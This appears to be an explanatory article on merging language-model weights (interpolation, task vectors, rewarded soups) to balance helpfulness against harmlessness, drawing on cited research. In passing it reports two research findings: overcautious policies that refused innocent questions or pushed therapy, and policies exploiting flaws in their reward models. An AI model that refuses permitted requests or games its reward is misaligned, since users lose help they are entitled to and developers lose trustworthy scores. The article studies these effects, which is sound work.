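# Weight interpolation and model merging for trading off alignment objectives

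## What does it mean to average or subtract the weights of language models?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. When two copies of the same model are trained further in different ways, each weight in one copy still corresponds to a weight in the other, so a developer can average the copies weight by weight, or subtract one from the other, and run the result as a new model without more training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, use this arithmetic largely to handle conflicting goals. They train a separate copy on each goal, then mix the copies' weights to get a model whose behavior is somewhere in between.

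The two goals are usually helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the home address of a United States senator and scored the answers with two automatic graders, one for each goal. An answer that supplied an address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a refusal scored −0.46 and 15.13. Training a chatbot to prefer either answer therefore hurts one of the two scores. A better-written answer can reduce the conflict. When a user asked for help with a phishing site, a bare refusal scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. A refusal that also offered help with a legitimate website scored 11.81 and 12.31, which is more helpful but still somewhat less harmless.

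Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Graders trained only on human judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of harmlessness, and vice versa. Graders trained on both kinds of data could predict both, and the larger ones did so more easily. A tenfold emphasis on harmlessness lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a grader with 13 million weights and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Consistent with this, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 graders from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, all small by current standards, and found that those trained for both goals often did worse than those trained for one. Size seems to help a grader recognise both goals, but the developer must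 still decide which answer to prefer when the goals conflict, as they do over the senator's address.

In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), putting more emphasis on helpfulness in the training signal produced models that were more helpful but also more harmful, and each new setting required fine-tuning the base model again. A developer who wants to compare ten balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, or offer them to different customers, therefore needs ten training runs. Merging is an attempt to get the same range of models from two.

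### How training sets the weights

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages in which language models get their weights. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of questions with good answers. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

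The graders in the senator example are reward models. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response people preferred, and fine-tune a language model to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Training fits these numbers to the formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a predicted preference of about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. The refusal's helpfulness score of −0.46 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another response's score.

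Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the SFT model against the reward model. A language model in this role is a policy, written π, because it chooses responses. It generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

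The first term is the average reward, and the second penalizes drift. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy far from its starting point can score highly with responses that people don't want.

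This process can also produce a bad balance. Bai and colleagues found that some of their early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A stock refusal was probably enough to earn a good harmlessness score, so harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness, and the policies overdid it. Bai and colleagues did more training, with a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF, but this only partly solved the problem.

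Many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) so that these later stages need fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction for each chosen weight matrix, equal to the product of two much thinner matrices. Adding the correction to the original matrix gives ordinary weights again, so developers can also average or subtract the weights of copies trained with LoRA.

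### Averaging, adding and subtracting

Let θ stand for the full list of a model's weights. Weight interpolation takes a weighted average of two such lists:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

The merging coefficient λ is the second model's share of the average. With more than two models, each has its own nonnegative coefficient, and the coefficients sum to one.

A toy network with two weights is enough to see the operation at work. It takes a number, multiplies it by the first weight, and multiplies the result by the second. Before fine-tuning its weights are θ₀ = (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning for helpfulness moves them to θ₁ = (1.8, 2.2), and fine-tuning a fresh copy for harmlessness moves them to θ₂ = (1.2, 1.2). A merge with λ = 0.25 gives

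(0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 1.2, 0.75 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 1.2) = (1.65, 1.95),

and an even merge, with λ = 0.5, gives (1.5, 1.7). Trying another λ costs a few operations per weight.

Subtraction isolates what training changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference the name task vector:

τ = θ_after − θ_before.

In the toy network, the helpfulness vector is τ₁ = (0.8, 0.2) and the harmlessness vector is τ₂ = (0.2, −0.8). Applying a task vector to a model of the same architecture means adding a scaled copy of the vector to the model's weights, θ_new = θ + ατ. Starting from θ₀, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0.5 moves the weights halfway there, and α above 1 moves them further than fine-tuning did. A negative α subtracts the vector. Suppose a third copy, fine-tuned on toxic comments, ends at (0.6, 2.6). Its task vector is (−0.4, 0.6),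 and subtracting half of that from θ₀ gives (1.2, 1.7), which should be less toxic than θ₀ if the method works. Ilharco and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce less toxic text.

When the models share a starting point, interpolation is a special case of adding task vectors, since

(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ = θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ₁ + λτ₂.

Adding half of each vector to θ₀ gives (1.5, 1.7), the even merge again. Adding both vectors in full gives (2.0, 1.4), which no interpolation of the two copies can reach. This difference affects risk because interpolation stays between models that someone has trained and can test, whereas addition and subtraction can produce weights outside that range, with no trained model beyond them.

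Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one, because signals pass through many layers of weights. Averaging tends to work when both networks descend from the same pre-trained model, because models on the straight line between them then usually perform about as well as the two ends would suggest. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity. λ specifies only each model's share of the weights, so even an equal merge must be tested to find out how helpful and how harmless it is.

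### Which compromises are worth having

To judge a set of models on two rewards at once, researchers use the Pareto front. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both rewards and better on at least one. The front consists of the models that no other model dominates. Take four invented models:

| Model | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | on the front |
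| B | 6 | 7 | on the front |
| C | 5 | 4 | dominated by B |
| D | 2 | 9 | on the front |

B is more helpful and more harmless than C, so there is no reason to deploy C, even though C is more harmless than A and more helpful than D. The rewards alone don't determine which of A, B and D is best, because switching from one to another gains on one goal and loses on the other, so someone has to decide how much each goal matters.

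The front depends on which models are compared, so without B, model C would be on it. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true front for a real task is unknown, since better data or a better algorithm might always push it outward. A fair test of merging therefore holds the starting model, the data and the training algorithm fixed, and compares merged models with models trained directly for each balance of objectives.

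### What the alternatives cost

In reward mixing, the developer trains directly for a balance between two rewards by choosing a preference weight μ for the second reward and training one policy on (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂. The approach remains standard. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varies the weight in a sum of this form for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses no reward models but still traces its trade-off curves at five weights between 0.2 and 0.8. Reward mixing lets the developer train for exactly the balance they want, but Rame and colleagues stress that a small change in preference can require a quite different policy. Covering many users therefore takes a fine grid of weights, with a separate training run for each. In steps of one tenth, two rewards allow 11 weightings, three allow 66 and four allow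 286, whereas interpolation needs only one training run per reward.

The other alternative, prediction ensembling, keeps the specialised models separate, runs all of them on every query, and averages their outputs, which for a language model are the probabilities of the next token. This differs from averaging weights. Given the input 1, the two fine-tuned toy networks output 1.8 × 2.2 = 3.96 and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, which average to 2.70, while the even merge outputs 1.5 × 1.7 = 2.55. The results differ because the network multiplies its weights together, and the difference shrinks as the two copies' weights get closer.

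For two rewards and eleven balances, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Training runs | Models to store | Models in memory and running per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mixing | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Prediction ensembling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight interpolation | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last column matters a lot for a widely used model, because a developer pays for training once and for inference on every query. An ensemble's extra computation brings only a modest benefit, at least in image classification. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that ensembles were often slightly more accurate on the standard test, while averaged weights were often slightly better on images unlike the training data.

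If a developer already knows the right balance and wants only that one, reward mixing needs one training run, while a merge needs two. Choosing λ also requires generating and scoring responses from each candidate merge, though this takes far less compute than training.

### Origins

Weight averaging began with checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from successive points in a single training run. Song and Zheng (2026), in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace it to 2018, when researchers averaged checkpoints and got networks that did better on new data; Wortsman and colleagues also credit work from 2016. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged separate fine-tuning runs that differed in settings such as the learning rate. Developers normally keep the best run and discard the rest, but an average of several runs reached 90.94% accuracy on the ImageNet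 benchmark, against 90.78% for the best single run. Later that year Ilharco and colleagues combined models trained on different tasks and introduced subtraction. In 2023 Rame and colleagues applied averaging to reinforcement learning, with a different reward for each copy, which extended it to alignment objectives. Commercial developers also adopted merging. Lambert cites Cohere's model Command A, which was made by training specialists and merging their weights. By 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, were instead combining specialists by distillation, which trains one student model on its own outputs under the guidance of several specialised teachers. Distillation requires an extra training stage that merging avoids, and Lambert notes that its use is far from universal among laboratories.

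## Why can separately fine-tuned models be averaged at all?

Averaging can fail because networks have many layers and, less obviously, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Two networks that agree on every input can therefore have a useless average. In the toy network above, the weights (1.8, 2.2) and (−1.8, −2.2) both multiply the input by 3.96, but their average is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

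The same thing can happen inside a language model. Its attention layers control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. If the row vectors x_m and x_n represent two tokens, the head scores the relevance of the second to the first as

score(m, n) = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ.

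The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that sum to one. Reversing the sign of every number in both matrices leaves every score the same, because the minus signs cancel: (−W_Q)(−W_K)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. No test of the model's outputs could reveal the change. But an even merge of the original and the reversed copy has a query matrix of ½W_Q + ½(−W_Q) = 0, and its key matrix is zero too. Every score is then zero, so every token gets the same share and the head can no longer pick out the relevant ones. If this happens to every head, the whole layer loses that ability. An uneven merge also does damage. Setting λ = 0.25, for example, halves both matrices, which cuts every score to a quarter of its original value.

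Sign reversal is only one such symmetry. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe the full set in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. In standard attention, replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹ gives an equivalent head for any invertible matrix U. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which puts a rotation between the two matrices that depends on the distance between tokens. This rules out most choices of U, but sign reversal (U = −I) still works. Elsewhere in the network, swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the output, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

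The basic reason merging can work is that two fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model start with their hidden units in the same order and with the same signs, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb this arrangement. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights end up with matching arrangements.

### Barriers and linear mode connectivity

To find out whether two models can be averaged, researchers test the models on the straight line between them. Let L(θ) be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The loss barrier, in the form that Tran and colleagues use, is

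B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over t in [0, 1] of [L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1 − t)L(θ_B)].

The loss barrier between two models is the largest amount by which a merged model's loss exceeds the weighted average of the two models' own losses. If the barrier is about zero, the two models are linearly mode connected (a "mode" is a well-trained setting of the weights).

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier definition, the highest error on the line minus the plain mean of the errors at the ends. The two definitions agree when the models are equally good. If one model has an error of 10%, the other 20%, and the error rises evenly between them, the earlier definition gives a barrier of 5 points and the later one gives zero. The later definition suits alignment better, because a copy trained for helpfulness and a copy trained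 for harmlessness will rarely do equally well on either goal.

A low-loss curve between two models does not mean that averaging them will work, because every weighted average lies on the straight line between them. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) built such curves between independently trained image generators in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*.

If the loss barrier between two models is zero, the merged model's loss on the data used to measure the barrier is no higher than the weighted average of the two models' losses, but it isn't necessarily lower.

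A second version of linear mode connectivity uses accuracy. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) states it for two models with about the same error rate:

Err(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ Err(θ_A) for every α between 0 and 1.

Preserving accuracy guarantees less than preserving loss, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) explains how very wide networks can keep their accuracy after merging while their loss gets worse. In these networks, the merged model's output at layer ℓ is λ^ℓ times one model's output plus (1 − λ)^ℓ times the other's, so outputs shrink with depth. Suppose two three-layer networks both give the right answer a score of 4 and the wrong answer a score of 0. With λ = 1/2, the merged network gives them scores of 1 and 0. The right answer still scores highest, but its probability has dropped from 98% to 73%. Rescaling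 the outputs can reduce the problem. A chatbot normally samples its words from such probabilities, so a merged language model could keep its score on a multiple-choice test and still write differently.

The version that matters most for alignment has several rewards. Rame and colleagues introduced it for rewarded soups, which are interpolations of policies that were each trained on a different reward. They require that

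R_k(Σλ_iθ_i) ≥ Σλ_iR_k(θ_i) for every reward k,

whatever the coefficients. For two policies, this is the same as a loss barrier of zero with −R_k as the loss, for all the rewards at once. Take models A and D from the earlier table, which scored 9 and 2 for helpfulness and 2 and 9 for harmlessness. If the condition holds, their even merge scores at least 5.5 on both.

The condition sets only a minimum, which may be well below what is possible. Model B in the same table scored 6 and 7. Rame and colleagues therefore treat the claim that merged models are on the Pareto front as a separate hypothesis. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that, with the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a given mix of rewards need not be an interpolation. The condition also covers only the behavior that the rewards measure, and only on average,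 so a merged model could satisfy it and still answer some dangerous prompts that the harmless copy would have refused.

### How much training the copies must share

The founding experiment, by Frankle and colleagues, used image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random image order and different random distortions. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies, counting a rise of less than 2% as no barrier.

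With k = 0, the copies shared only their random initial weights. For every network except the smallest, which read handwritten digits, the error of networks interpolated between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. This barrier disappeared when the copies split after a short period of shared training. ResNet-20 needed 2,000 shared steps, or 3% of its training, while ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, needed 20%. Frankle and colleagues also tested whether the barrier disappeared because copies that split later had less time to drift apart. They gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run after the split, however late it came, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs.

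Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested a setup closer to how developers merge models now. They fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet twice on the same new task, such as reading chest X-rays or recognising sketches. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, and some of the interpolated models did slightly better than both. Pairs of networks trained on the new task from scratch had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights.

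The weights of the fine-tuned copies were usually much closer together than those of networks trained from scratch. On a set of ordinary photographs, the distances were 193 and 815. On the X-rays, however, they were 200 and 255, and the networks trained from scratch still had a barrier, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The two pairs differed far more in how similar their internal features were. In one middle layer, the similarity was 0.61 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.0004 for the pair trained from scratch, where 1 means identical. This measure ignores the order of the neurons, which suggests that the pair trained from scratch had learned different features rather than the same features in a different order.

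Both experiments predate today's chatbots, but the pattern carries over to language models, provided that neither model's weights have moved too far from their shared starting point. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced barrier along a long SFT run with a model of 1.7 billion weights, but severe ones between Qwen2.5 models and their coding versions, which had been trained further on the scale of pre-training.

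### Why closeness helps

A short calculation shows what happens when the models are close. Let f(θ) be a model's output for one fixed input, let θ̄ = Σλ_iθ_i be the merged weights, and let δ_i = θ_i − θ̄ be the displacement of model i from the merge. Taylor's theorem gives

f(θ_i) = f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄) · δ_i + terms of order ‖δ_i‖²,

where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Multiply each equation by λ_i and add them up. The displacements cancel, because Σλ_iδ_i = 0, and the gradient term disappears with them:

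Σλ_if(θ_i) = f(θ̄) + terms of order Δ²,

where Δ is the largest displacement. The left side is the output of a prediction ensemble, so the merged model nearly matches the ensemble. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, had already used averaged checkpoints as a cheap approximation to an ensemble.

In the toy network, the gap between the ensemble and the merge grows with the square of the distance between the copies. For the two fine-tuned copies, the ensemble output was 2.70 and the even merge gave 2.55, a gap of 0.15. If both copies move halfway toward their average, to (1.65, 1.95) and (1.35, 1.45), the ensemble gives 2.5875 and the merge still gives 2.55, so the gap falls to 0.0375, a quarter of its earlier size. Copies ten times as far apart would have a gap a hundred times as large. For the pair with reversed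 signs, the ensemble outputs 3.96 and the merge outputs 0, so the neglected terms are as large as the ensemble's output. Even a small gap can matter, for instance when noisy training labels affect weight averages and ensembles differently.

Models can safely be further apart when the gradient changes slowly between them. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) links this to the experiments on shared training: once a network's gradients stop changing during training, the ensemble and the averaged model become nearly identical. Shared early training may therefore help because it takes both copies past the stage when the gradients change most. Models can also be too close together. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that averaging gains nothing if all the models make the same predictions. They got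 good results from runs that shared a starting point but used moderately different settings, and the merged model still matched the ensemble even though they did not force the weights to stay close.

The same expansion works with a reward R_k in place of f. To first order, the merged policy's reward equals the weighted average of the separate policies' rewards. Near a peak, the reward curves downward in every direction, so the merged policy's reward is higher than that average, as the condition for rewarded soups requires. If the reward curves upward between the policies, the merged policy's reward is lower.

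An ensemble may still be a poor compromise. Suppose the helpful copy begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, while the harmless copy does the reverse. Averaging their probabilities gives a model that complies with about half of such requests, which few developers would consider a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Nearly straight paths in reinforcement learning

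Recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) stays in a region where first-order approximations work well. In RLVR, a rule checks each response, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's values across checkpoints from an RLVR run. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect line and 0 when the line explains none of the variation. Most values were near 0.8, and over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. For SFT on the same base model, the values centered on about 0.4.

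The outputs also changed almost linearly. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities that successive checkpoints gave to the tokens of a fixed set of texts, and the R² values were again concentrated near 0.8. The pattern held in 13 settings, which covered models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, two model families and several training algorithms. The paths stayed straight at a learning rate ten times higher, so small learning rates were not the cause. The likely cause is noise in the reward. Every token in a response gets the same reward, based on the final answer, so most of the detail in the training signal cancels out over many steps and leaves a steady drift in one direction. Supporting this, adding artificial noise to SFT raised its median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58.

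If RLVR training moves a model's weights along a straight line, then interpolating halfway between the original and trained weights gives roughly the checkpoint from the middle of the run. Extrapolating past the end of training works only for a while. When Wang and colleagues extended the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300, performance on a mathematics test peaked at around step 900 and then declined.

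Linear change within each run doesn't guarantee that two different runs can be merged. The line between their endpoints lies on neither run's path, and their changes can interact. Suppose the toy network starts at (1, 2), with output 2. One run moves it to (2, 2) and another to (1, 4). Along each path, both the weights and the output change in a straight line, and each run ends with an output of 4. Yet the even merge, (1.5, 3), outputs 4.5, and adding both task vectors gives (2, 4), with an output of 8, where a linear model would give 6. Ruling out such interactions would require testing models between the two runs, but Wang and colleagues studied one run at a time. They also used rewards that a rule can check, not learned scores for helpfulness or harmlessness.

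Merging also does not need straight paths. SFT paths are much less straight, but the long SFT run that Baumann and colleagues tested still had no pronounced barrier.

### Models trained separately

If differences in neuron order are part of the problem, one remedy is permutation matching, which looks for the ordering of one network's neurons that best fits the other's and applies it before averaging. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the network computes. The match need not be close for every weight. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that permutation matching mainly aligns the directions in which each layer has its strongest effect, and that this brings the merged layer's outputs closer to those of the original layers.

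The method has worked for pairs of image classifiers, but *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence is mostly about pairs. An ordering of neurons that lets network A merge with B may not let it merge with C, which is a problem for combining several independent models. However, loss barriers among three networks shrank as the networks got wider.

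Language models are harder still, because reordering neurons doesn't account for the symmetries inside attention. Tran and colleagues first match the heads of the two models, then search for the matrix U that best aligns each pair. In six-layer models where only the first attention layer had been trained separately, this reduced the barrier to around 10% of its original height, while matching the heads alone left between 41% and 96%. When the whole model had been trained separately, the method removed the barrier only on small datasets, and failed on ImageNet and all three large language-modelling benchmarks they tried. Tran and colleagues can't prove that their alignment is the best possible, so a better one might exist. For now, developers who want to merge large language models need to start from copies of the same pre-trained model.

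## How do rewarded soups trade one reward off against another?

Rame and colleagues build a shared starting point into their recipe for a rewarded soup, which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained language model to follow instructions. This is the shared starting model.
2. Make one copy for each reward, and train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward alone. Everything else about the runs stays the same.
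3. Interpolate the weights of the trained copies, θ = Σλ_iθ_i, with many different sets of coefficients, such as λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for two rewards.
4. Generate responses from each of these models on validation prompts, which played no part in training, and keep the model whose scores best fit the user's preferences.

Rewarded soups differ from reward mixing mainly in letting developers choose the balance between rewards after training, from models they have already scored. Reward mixing requires that choice before training, when developers can't yet see what each balance would do to the model. If users' preferences change later, developers using a soup only need to choose a new λ.

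### The two working hypotheses

The method depends on two hypotheses, neither of which has been proved in general. One is that linear mode connectivity holds for every reward at once. If it does, then on a plot of one reward against the other, the curve of merged models lies on or above the straight line between the two specialists.

The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that for every model on the Pareto front, some interpolation does equally well on every reward. This would guarantee much more than the first hypothesis. Suppose a user wants to maximize (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, with 0 < μ < 1. The best model for this user must be on the front, because any model that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. If the hypothesis holds, some λ gives an interpolation that matches the best model on both rewards, and so is just as good for the user.

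Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case where each reward is a quadratic function of the weights. Outside that case, they rely on experiments. They test connectivity by comparing the merged models with the straight line, and optimality by comparing the merged models with policies trained on mixed rewards.

### Experiments with LLaMA-7B

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, after fine-tuning on a set of instructions called Alpaca. Rame and colleagues trained the copies with LoRA and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The responses were very short, between 16 and 32 tokens. There were five tasks with two rewards each:

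| Task | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reuters news | Completeness | Faithfulness to the article |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Completeness | Faithfulness to the post |
| Answers to technical questions | Answer quality | Answer quality, from a different model |
| Movie reviews | Answer quality | Answer quality, from a different model |
| Conversational assistant | Answer quality | Answer quality, from a different model |

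On every task, the curve of merged models lay above the straight line between the specialists, as connectivity requires. It also passed through the point that reward mixing reached with equal weights. For the two summary tasks, Rame and colleagues trained more policies on other weightings to get a full reward-mixing curve for comparison.

They compared the curves by hypervolume, which they defined as the area between a curve and an ideal point with high scores on both rewards, so lower is better. On news summaries, the soup had a hypervolume of 0.367 and reward mixing had 0.340, so the soup was about 8% worse. On Reddit summaries, the soup had 1.176 and reward mixing had 1.186, so the soup was less than 1% better. They gave no margin of error, so the Reddit result is best read as a tie.

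In one example, the models summarized a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness specialist covered the killings, the motive and the resulting no-go zones, and was cut off at the length limit. The faithfulness specialist wrote only, "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The summaries mostly got shorter as λ rose, but those from the merged models between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4 also included a detail that neither specialist had mentioned, the death toll of nine.

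On the assistant task, Rame and colleagues also trained one copy on each of four reward models and averaged the copies equally, with λ = ¼ for each. They concluded that the average traded off all four rewards successfully, so the method isn't limited to pairs.

The four rewards were closely related, though. All came from reward models built by OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. According to OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, it trained them on shared datasets to predict which answer people would judge better. For one of the four, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), those datasets included the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that also supplied the prompts for the assistant task. The four models were therefore different estimates of much the same thing, and none scored harmlessness separately. Copies trained on them were unlikely to develop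 opposite habits, such as answering a dangerous request and refusing it.

The summary rewards measured more distinct qualities, but they didn't conflict much either. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses from an SFT model the same way, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Rewards for summary quality and faithfulness agreed on 44% of pairs, using the same faithfulness detector as Rame and colleagues. Helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on only 26%, so the more helpful response was usually the less harmless one. When rewards are nearly independent, a policy can often improve on one without losing much on the other, so there is little trade-off for any method to handle badly.

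Rewarded soups did less well on pairs of rewards that conflict more. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan et al., 2024) tested helpfulness against harmlessness and against humor with Llama-2 7B, and reward mixing consistently beat the soups.

Another weakness is that Rame and colleagues scored their language policies with the same reward models they had used to train them. They acknowledge that policies can exploit flaws in such rewards. Lee and colleagues found a clear case when they scored existing responses with reward models they had not used in training. On one dataset, policies weighted heavily toward harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model scored these refusals highly, but the new one scored them poorly. The flaw affected every method they tested, so it may not change which method performs best. But a model that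 looks like a good compromise on the training rewards could be neither helpful nor noticeably safer in use.

Rame and colleagues ran some outside checks on the news summaries. They measured perplexity, which is high when a separate language model gives the text a low probability, and rated the summaries with a classifier of news quality. The merged models scored between the two specialists on these measures. These checks are good evidence that merging didn't damage the writing, but they don't test whether people would agree with the balance between the rewards.

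### When soups beat reward mixing, and when they don't

The experiments outside language test a wider range of reward pairs. For image captioning, Rame and colleagues used standard metrics that compare a generated caption with human-written ones. BLEU1 measures how many of the caption's words appear in the human captions, and ROUGE measures how much of the human captions it covers. A network trained only on BLEU1 lost some of its ROUGE score. Interpolation produced a range of compromises between the two, and both the soup and reward mixing had a hypervolume of 0.140.

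The result depended on the choice of formulas. With BLEU4 and ROUGE, the soup was clearly ahead of reward mixing. BLEU4, which is based on matching four-word sequences, is more similar to ROUGE than BLEU1 is. With BLEU1 and METEOR, reward mixing was ahead. METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches, was the outlier because training on it made the other scores worse.

Captioning also provided a better test on rewards not used in training. Merges of the BLEU1 and ROUGE specialists scored higher on other metrics than a linear interpolation of the specialists' own scores. The best λ depended on which training reward the new metric resembled more. These metrics are still related measures of overlap with human captions, so the test shows that the gains carry over to similar rewards.

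For image generation, the rewards came from two models of aesthetic taste, one trained on rated photographs and the other on a mixture of real-life and manga-style images. The soup's curve was better than reward mixing's. With λ at 0.1 or 0.2, the merged model beat the photograph specialist on its own reward. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the random variation in individual training runs, a benefit that reward mixing doesn't have. When they added a third reward, for safe-for-work images, reward mixing did better. The safety detector was less likely to flag low-quality images, so this reward conflicted with the other two.

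In a test with a simulated humanoid, one copy of the policy learned to run with a reward for speed alone, and the other with an added penalty for large movements. The merged policies scored above the straight line between the two copies' scores, but a policy trained directly with half the penalty did slightly better.

Rame and colleagues conclude that soups do best, relative to reward mixing, when the rewards are similar. They argue that opposing rewards are harder because training on them may move the copies further apart, which could break the connectivity between them, and because the guarantee from their quadratic case becomes weaker. This matters for alignment because helpfulness and harmlessness often oppose each other. Longer training seems to be less of a problem, since the soups still worked after twice as many training steps on news summaries and captions.

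One remedy combines the two methods. In captioning, Rame and colleagues trained an extra policy on an equal mixture of BLEU1 and ROUGE, then interpolated between this policy and each of the BLEU1 and ROUGE specialists. The new curve was better than the original soup's, so the original was not strictly optimal. A developer with the budget for four or five runs could train a few policies on mixed rewards and interpolate between neighbours. Rame and colleagues also propose training one policy on all the rewards first and using it as the starting model for the specialists.

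### What two training runs buy

The main argument for soups is that two training runs cover every balance between two rewards. To measure this, Rame and colleagues imagined users whose preference weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They compared giving each user the best of eleven soups, all made from the same two runs, with giving each user the best of M policies trained on mixed rewards. Reward mixing matched the soups' average reward only when M was much larger than two. With only a few policies, many users got one trained for a different balance from their own.

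Two other teams measured the training cost in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour:

| Comparison | Reward mixing | Rewarded soup |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 5 balances | 1,477.1 hours (5 runs) | 622.7 hours (2 runs) |
| Lee and colleagues, 11 balances | 101.94 hours (11 runs) | 18.53 hours (2 runs) |

A single run took about the same number of hours with either method, roughly 300 in Yang and colleagues' comparison and 9.3 in Lee and colleagues'. The saving therefore comes entirely from doing fewer runs, and it disappears when a developer needs only one balance between rewards. *MOSLIM* (2025) reports 400 hours for a rewarded soup and 196 for reward mixing, which is about the ratio expected from training two specialists instead of one policy on a fixed mixture.

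Soups also no longer require the least compute to cover many preferences. Lee and colleagues trained one policy to follow a balance written in the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". This took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as the soup. They compared the two methods on helpfulness and harmlessness by hypervolume, the area measured from a poor reference point, so higher is better. The single policy scored 10.59 and the soup scored 8.79.

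### Choosing λ

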